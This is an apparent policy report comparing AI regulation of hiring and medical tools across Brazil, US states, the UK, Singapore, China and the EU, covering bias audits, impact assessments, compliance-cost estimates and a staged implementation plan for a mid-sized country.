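Brazil's Senate approved bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed nearly 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote until the two houses agreed on a text (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On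 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, along with 37 related bills (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). There is no sign of a vote since then.

The Brazilian Senate's text follows the EU in banning some uses of AI and listing others, including recruitment, as high-risk. It requires an "algorithmic impact assessment" instead of a conformity assessment. The developer or deployer must examine the risks to fundamental rights and publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets, whereas the EU keeps most of a provider's evidence confidential. The bill also gives people the right to an explanation, to contest a decision and to ask for human review. It has no equivalent of the EU's long list of technical requirements, so two companies could assess similar tools in very different ways.

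Brazil would also need institutions to supervise these assessments. The government has sent Congress a companion bill to create a national system of AI regulators, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). A separate consumer bill provides for audits to combat algorithmic discrimination. It passed a Chamber committee in June, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), but is still far from becoming law.

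### The audit bills in New Jersey and New York State

Lawmakers in New Jersey and New York State have tried to extend New York City's approach statewide. Bills in New Jersey would have banned the sale of hiring tools that had not undergone a bias audit in the past year. This would have moved the duty from employers to vendors and spared small employers from arranging audits.

New Jersey's 2024–25 legislative session ended in January 2026 without such a law, but in December 2025 the state's civil rights agency adopted rules on disparate impact that also cover automated hiring tools.

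In New York State, one proposal would have required employers to have their hiring tools analysed for disparate impact every year, publish a summary and send it to the state's labour department. The filings would have given officials a list of employers that use such tools, which New York City lacks. A broader proposal, the New York AI Act, would require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to have them independently audited, and would let people sue. Neither appears to have become law, and bills that have not passed by the end of 2026 will have to start again in the next session.

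### Colorado

Colorado came closer than any other state to a general duty to assess AI. Its 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year. A company that did all this would have had a presumption in its favour if the attorney general sued. The presumption resembles the one EU providers get from following a harmonised standard, but the Colorado law did not require an outside body to check the assessment.

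The law never took effect in that form. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about the burden on companies. In August 2025 lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Deployers must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review.

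A rejected applicant in Denver will therefore learn more about their own case than one in New York City, but nothing about how the tool treats women or older people as groups, because nobody is required to measure that.

### California, Illinois and Connecticut

California has two sets of rules. The civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep relevant records for four years. They do not require testing, but if someone sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what the results were, and how the employer responded.

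Suppose an employer tests its ranking tool and finds that Black applicants reach the shortlist at 70% of the rate for white applicants. The test will help the employer's defence if it fixes the tool, but will help the plaintiff if it ignores the result. An employer that never tested has no results to show the court, so avoiding a test is less attractive than in New York City. However, the incentive works only if applicants sue, and they usually have no figures to base a case on.

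California's privacy rules require businesses above certain size thresholds to assess the risks and benefits before using personal data in an automated system that makes significant decisions, such as hiring. A business must review the assessment at least every three years, and has until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before the rules took effect in January 2026. It must send the privacy agency a summary, and the full report on request. The rules cover only automated systems that replace or substantially replace human decisions, so a ranking tool can fall outside them if a recruiter properly reviews each file.

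Illinois relies on liability and notice. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) explains that since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation for an employer there to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to fail to tell employees that it uses AI for employment decisions. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Two lawyers who advise employers wrote the article.

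Illinois has not settled what the notice must contain. Draft rules would require employers to name the tool and its vendor, say which decisions it affects and which data it uses, and give a contact for questions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers would include the notice in job advertisements and give it to current employees every year. The state postponed the hearing on these rules in June. Employers must already give notice, so for now they have to judge for themselves what to include.

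Connecticut passed SB 5 in 2026, and its hiring rules start on 1 October 2027. The rules use New York City's term "automated employment decision tool" but define it more broadly, covering any tool whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. If the recruiter in the earlier Manhattan example read every file and gave the ranking no more weight than experience, the employer would need no audit in New York City but would probably have to give notice in Connecticut.

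The notice must identify the tool, its purpose, the personal data it analyses and the source of that data. Lawmakers removed two stronger duties from earlier versions: to inform people about their right to opt out of data processing, and to state the core reasons for an unfavourable decision. Employers cannot defend themselves by blaming the tool. They do not have to test their tools, but courts and the state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account.

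### Why most states did not require audits

The dates only weakly support the idea that other states left out audits because of New York City's poor record. Colorado and Illinois passed their laws in May and August 2024, more than a year before the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective, though lawmakers could have known about the early study that found few published audits. The explanation fits Connecticut better, because it acted after the Comptroller's report and borrowed from the city's law but left out the audit. However, the two employment lawyers do not say that the city's experience was the reason.

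Existing law probably mattered more. Illinois and California already had agencies and courts that handle discrimination claims, so they could extend discrimination law to AI without needing a new profession of auditors. Such laws also cover age and disability, which New York City's audit does not cover. To require audits, lawmakers would have had to decide who may audit, what auditors measure and who checks their work. New York City left much of this open, with the results described earlier.

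California's privacy rules require some businesses to have a yearly cybersecurity audit by a qualified and independent professional, who may be an employee. For automated decisions, however, California accepts the company's own risk assessment. That field lacks the established standards and experienced auditors that cybersecurity has.

Businesses also lobbied against the cost. Colorado's lawmakers backed away even from an assessment that companies could have done themselves, so the auditor's independence cannot have been the only objection. Giving notice costs businesses little, and few politicians want to argue that employers should use hiring software secretly.

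These reasons are understandable, but liability and notice work badly without figures. An applicant who knows that software ranked them still cannot tell whether it ranks women lower. A state could combine the two approaches by requiring large employers to calculate selection rates each year and report them to the civil rights agency without publishing them. This would be less useful to applicants than New York City's disclosure, but it would give the agency initial evidence to work from and employers less reason to avoid testing.

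### Voluntary assurance in Britain and Singapore

The United Kingdom has no general law requiring AI assessments. Its government has tried to build a market in which companies buy assurance because customers, investors or insurers want it. A government study published in 2024 counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, 84 of which specialised in it.

The size of the market is a poor guide to its quality. In a plan published in September 2025, the British government accepted that buyers struggle to judge assurance services, that skilled people are scarce and that assessors often cannot get the information they need. It promised an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts who would develop a code of ethics and describe the skills assessors need. It thought that certifying individual professionals was the most promising way to raise quality, but that it was too early to accredit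 AI assurance firms because the standards were not ready. This is a sensible order of work. In the meantime, a British company with a biased ranking tool can decide not to buy an assessment, although discrimination and data protection law still apply to the company.

Singapore encourages companies to assess their AI systems and gives them a tool for doing so. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, combines questions about a company's procedures with software tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. The company gets a report that it can show to customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not certify that a system is safe or free of bias.

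In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the country's media regulator ran a pilot on how to test applications built on generative AI. They paired 17 organisations that used such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants learned little from general benchmarks, because the risks depended on how each organisation used its application. They rarely had suitable test data and often had to create it. Testing only the final output could hide where an error arose, so they recommended also checking the application's intermediate steps. Many used another language model to grade the answers and concluded that people need to check its grading.

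These lessons apply equally to hiring tools, and they support letting assessors see more than final scores. The pilot showed that outside testing is practical when both sides cooperate, but the participants had volunteered, and the pilot did not measure whether testing made the applications safer.

### China's filings and security assessments

Since March 2022, China has required providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. The filing includes the provider's own assessment of the algorithm. Officials publish basic information about each filed algorithm in a public register, and New York City has no comparable register. The filing requirement would not normally cover a private employer's ranking tool.

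Public chatbots and similar services with the same potential influence have had to pass a security assessment and complete a filing before launch since August 2023. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out detailed tests in 2024, before a national standard followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, the provider could do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and had to meet numerical limits:

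- at least 96% of a manual sample of 4,000 items of training data had to be acceptable;
- at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions had to be acceptable;
- the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer.

European standards bodies have not yet set thresholds like these for the AI Act. An assessor can apply such thresholds without deciding what "appropriate" means, although a service could still pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The definition of "unacceptable" is a harder problem, because it covers content that threatens state power or "core socialist values" as well as discrimination and dangerous advice. The procedure that catches unsafe answers therefore also enforces censorship. Another country could adopt the sampling method without the list of forbidden content.

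### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override all the American state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to do part of this without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, claiming it might force AI models to give false results. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Lawmakers replaced the law the next month, but they had been trying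 to rewrite it since well before the lawsuit.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it. No general override appears to have become law. According to Transformer's article on the three federal frontier bills, none of them would displace stronger state laws. In August the Washington Legal Foundation's article still described federal policy as uncertain and advised employers to expect more state requirements.

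If Congress passes an override, its effect on hiring will depend on the exceptions. The House's 2025 version exempted laws that apply equally to AI and everything else. Under that exception, California could probably have continued to treat a biased tool as ordinary employment discrimination. New York City's audit requirement and Connecticut's notice requirement would have been at much greater risk, because they apply only to employers that use an automated tool. Illinois's general ban on discrimination would have survived, but its specific duty to disclose the use of AI might not have.

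## What a jurisdiction needs before it can adopt either model

The AI Act and Local Law 144 both depend on institutions and data that took decades to build. A parliament can copy the text of either law in a few months, but it would still need those institutions and data.

### What the EU's model depends on

The EU's model needs:

- standards bodies that can turn phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy into tests;
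- an accreditation body that can judge whether an assessor understands AI;
- assessors for the systems that providers may not assess themselves;
- market surveillance authorities with enough staff to read documentation and test systems;
- a market large enough that vendors comply instead of leaving.

The EU already had all of these for toys and lifts, yet its AI standards are late and it has too few notified bodies. A country without assessors could rely on internal control, but it would then need strong market surveillance.

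In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff for supervision. It compared this with the 20 to 60 staff that data protection authorities in small member states usually had. One official could hardly supervise hiring tools, exam software and credit scoring, so the low figure makes sense only where existing regulators do most of the supervision.

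The Commission also acknowledged that the rules might make some products unprofitable. For example, a recruitment program might make money only if the vendor didn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission accepted the loss of such products and thought few vendors would leave a market that makes up about a fifth of world demand for AI. A country with 1% of world demand has less reason to expect vendors to stay.

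### What New York City's model depends on

A bias audit needs data on applicants' sex and race, which employers must be legally allowed to hold. French employers cannot normally record ethnicity, so they could not calculate New York City's ratios by race. Northern Ireland requires many employers to monitor whether applicants come from the Protestant or Catholic community, so an audit there could compare those groups. Each country would have to choose categories that fit its law and its history of discrimination.

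The audit also needs an accepted statistical test and enough applicants to apply it to. If a tool selects a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of another, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs roughly this many applicants in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

An auditor needs about 385 people in each group to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%. With rates of 10% and 8%, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the auditor needs about 3,200 people in each group. In a country of small firms, few employers would have enough records of their own to produce a meaningful audit.

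Finally, an agency must be able to find employers that publish no audit. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for New York City audits and found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. If employers had to file each audit with the agency, officials could compare the filings with vendors' customer lists to find employers that hadn't filed.

### What the EU's rules would cost a provider

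Nobody has measured the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, because they do not apply yet. The main figures are forecasts that Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) made for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, before the Act took its final form. They estimated a cost of €29,277 per system, assuming that the system costs €170,000 to develop and that labour costs €32 an hour. The Commission used the same figures but attributed only some of the costs to the provider.

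| Requirement | Estimated cost | How the Commission treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Assigned to the deployer |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Counted only for firms that do not already follow good practice |

The three counted items come to €10,780. The Commission deducted about a third for work that firms would do anyway and published an estimate of €6,000 to €7,000, less than a quarter of the study's total.

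Leaving out accuracy and robustness is hard to justify for a law meant to change the behaviour of careless firms, because those firms will have the most testing to catch up on. The hourly rate was also low, and most experts at the study's workshop thought it did not reflect what AI specialists earn. Doubling the rate would raise the study's total to about €40,000.

Outside assessment adds to this cost. Renda and colleagues estimated €23,000 for a full examination of one system, of which €18,200 would go to the notified body. The Commission estimated €3,000 to €7,500 for a review of the documentation, plus €1,000 to €2,000 a day for an initial audit of the provider's quality management.

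The largest disagreement is about the quality management system. For a firm with 100 employees and no such system, Renda and colleagues put the one-off cost of setting it up and getting one product certified at €193,000 to €330,050. A firm that only had to upgrade an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800. They added €71,400 a year in both cases, but €62,400 of that is a compliance officer's salary, which they acknowledge a firm with an existing system would pay anyway. That firm's additional yearly cost is therefore closer to €9,000.

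The Commission did not count the cost of setting up a quality management system. Its staff argued that most AI companies already had one and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) by ITIF, an American think tank. The impact assessment gives reasons to expect that makers of regulated products and of remote biometric systems already have one. Article 17 also requires one from a start-up that sells hiring software, which belongs to neither group.

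This dispute also affects estimates for the whole economy. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, noted that another think tank had used its figures in a paper that led to headlines about a cost of $36 billion. The Commission expected costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, plus about €100 million for verification. Its estimate left out quality management and assumed that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk.

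### Small firms and large firms

In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the Commission accepted that small firms would pay about as much per high-risk system as large ones. It argued that a small firm's software can still affect millions of people. This is a good reason to hold both to the same requirements, but the burden is much heavier for small firms. A cost of €7,000 is 4% of the average small or medium-sized firm's yearly value added (€174,000) and about 0.01% of the average large firm's (€71.6 million).

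Renda and colleagues also give a cost formula for firms with up to 100 employees, in which part of the cost is fixed and the rest grows with the number of staff. The table shows the results for firms that have no quality management system and want to certify one product.

| Employees | Cost in the first year | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
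| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

A hiring vendor would pay less because it assesses itself. Without the outside audits and reviews, the cost range for 100 employees falls to about €187,000–287,000, which is still many times the Commission's estimate.

Some firms told the researchers they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Others suggested sharing test facilities and legal advice, which would reduce the fixed costs. The EU has since simplified the paperwork for smaller firms. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* reported that the Commission expected simpler documentation to save these firms €225 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticised the package's savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided, and noted that no comprehensive impact assessment supported them.

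New York City's audit is much cheaper, although its market price is unclear because most auditors do not publish what they charge. In *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, Langley (2026), who sells these audits, advertises $1,950 for one tool and estimates that large firms charge in the low to middle five figures for complex audits. Langley also says employers need a new audit after every significant change to a tool, which the law does not require and which would bring him more business.

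An audit costs $1,950, less than the $2,000 maximum penalty for two days of unaudited use, so the fee alone is unlikely to explain why so few employers have published one. A small employer pays more per applicant than a large one, unless it can rely on an audit its vendor has arranged.

### When one country accepts another's assessment

Under a mutual recognition agreement, assessors in one country can certify products against another country's rules. A Canadian body with this power would check a face-matching system against the AI Act rather than Canadian law. The exporter doesn't need to hire a foreign assessor but still has to meet the foreign requirements.

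Article 39 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, allows assessors from outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies. Their country must have an agreement with the EU, and they must meet the conditions of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. This could help makers of biometric systems and medical devices. It makes no difference to the Toronto vendor, which can assess its own hiring tool and sign the declaration in Canada.

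Such agreements can fail for political reasons. In May 2021 the EU let its recognition of Swiss medical device assessments lapse during a wider dispute with Switzerland. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU, and Swiss certificates were no longer valid there. Switzerland continued to accept EU certificates because it needed the devices.

A country can also accept foreign certificates without an agreement, as Australia does for many medical devices. It should first find out what the foreign assessor examined. Industry experts told Renda and colleagues that notified bodies rarely, if ever, tested software products themselves under the medical device rules, partly because they lacked the expertise. The AI Act's requirements for medical devices do not apply until August 2028, so an EU certificate issued before then may not cover them.

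The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits what a country can demand of imported products. Members may regulate to protect health and safety, among other aims, but they may not favour domestic products or restrict trade more than necessary. They should base their rules on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate, and they should accept equivalent foreign assessments where possible. They must notify other members of draft rules that could significantly affect trade, as the EU did with the AI Act in 2021. The agreement covers goods, so it applies to a medical device, but a hiring tool sold as an online service may fall under the separate rules on services.

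A country could base its quality management rules on ISO/IEC 42001, which would be fairly easy to defend in a trade dispute. But the EU has found that standard unsuitable for its own law, so vendors might still need two sets of procedures. Under Article 40 of that law, the writers of European standards are to take account of international standards only if these are consistent with "Union values, fundamental rights and interests".

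Test results are harder to transfer than procedures. Under Article 42, the EU presumes that a system meets one of its data requirements if the provider trained and tested it on data from the setting where customers will use it. A hiring tool that worked well on French applicants may work badly in Kenya, where schools, employers and career paths differ.

### The "Brussels effect" and the postponement

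The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU. In the market version, companies follow the EU's rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several. In the political version, other governments copy the rules.

Because of the postponement, there is no evidence yet for the market version in hiring tools. No vendor has had to meet the high-risk requirements, and one that prepared for August 2026 has spent money that its slower competitors have not. If the effect exists, it should appear after December 2027, for example in accuracy figures that vendors also supply to customers outside the EU.

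Even then, the effect will probably be partial. A vendor is likely to use its one quality management system for all its products, but it can easily sell a bias-tested version in France and an untested one elsewhere. General-purpose models are harder to sell in separate versions because training them is expensive, and the EU did not postpone its main duties for them. Several American developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which is better evidence for the market version of this effect than anything in hiring.

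There is better evidence for the political version, in which other governments adopt similar rules. Vietnam passed a law with conformity assessments in December 2025, a few weeks after the Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules. But governments that copied the EU's design now have to decide whether to copy the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the EU's rules excessive and argues that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only postponed them. If she is right about the amendments, the rules that eventually take effect will be much the same, and the postponement will delay their influence but not end it.

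EU rules also spread by treaty. Some EU product law still applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit arrangement. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Published EU Acts* (2026) records that a committee held an inquiry into one article of the Digital Omnibus, apparently the one on machinery. Companies in Northern Ireland may have to follow that article whether or not it makes commercial sense.

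### A mid-sized country with no AI assessors

Suppose a country of 20 million people wants to regulate AI in hiring and in medicine. It has a medical device regulator and a law against sex discrimination, but no AI assessors. Its employers record applicants' sex but not their ethnicity.

A jurisdiction can rely on foreign reviews for most of its assessment of medical AI. Its regulator can accept EU certificates and US approvals, and require the manufacturer to submit the evidence behind them. It still needs local tests, because a program trained on European scans may do worse with other patients or older scanners. A hospital could run the program on past scans with known diagnoses before using it on patients.

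The number of sick patients in that test matters more than the total. If a program detects 90% of tumours in a test that includes 50 patients with tumours, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 200 such patients, it falls to about 4 points. Hospitals could pool their scans to reach that number.

For hiring tools, the country can import much less. The EU's declaration of conformity is the vendor's own statement, so accepting it means taking the vendor's word. The country should also ask for the technical documentation, and it has to set up the rest itself: a register of the tools in use, a method for measuring unequal results, and a small team of inspectors and statisticians.

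The country should consider how much vendors must pay to enter its market. Suppose a foreign vendor has 12 customers there and earns €1,500 a year from each (€18,000 in total). If the country required a separate €23,000 certificate, the vendor would lose money in the first year and might leave. If it accepted the vendor's EU documentation and required only a €5,000 local test, the vendor would still earn €13,000 that year.

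A sensible order would be:

| Stage | Hiring | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Employers and vendors register their tools, and the legislature decides which data employers may collect | The regulator registers AI devices and accepts foreign certificates |
| Second year | The largest employers report selection rates by sex in a trial, and the regulator then publishes a final method | Hospitals pool scans and test the devices already in use |
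| Third year | Employers prepare for the final method | Local tests become compulsory for new devices |
| Fourth year | Reporting becomes compulsory for large employers, and inspections begin | The regulator inspects hospitals and withdraws devices that perform badly |

The year of preparation gives companies time to comply. *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, reported that many companies expected to need more than 12 months to comply once the EU's standards were final. Employers that only have to count applicants should need less time, but their vendors may have to change the software to record the results.

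This order avoids the EU's mistake of fixing dates before the standards and authorities were ready, and New York City's mistake of requiring audits without knowing who uses the tools. However, it gives applicants little protection for three years. The country can reduce that problem by enforcing its existing discrimination law from the start, using the register to decide which employers to investigate.

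Universities could supply some of the missing expertise. If the country gave researchers the kind of access that Hartmann and colleagues want, it could have outside tests of hiring tools before it had any commercial assessors. Some of those researchers might later work for the regulator.

The country could accredit its own AI assessors last. A domestic assessor makes sense once there are enough local sellers of medical or biometric AI to pay for one, and an agreement under Article 39 would help only if those companies exported to the EU. Until then, foreign assessors can certify the systems, and the country can spend its money on inspectors.
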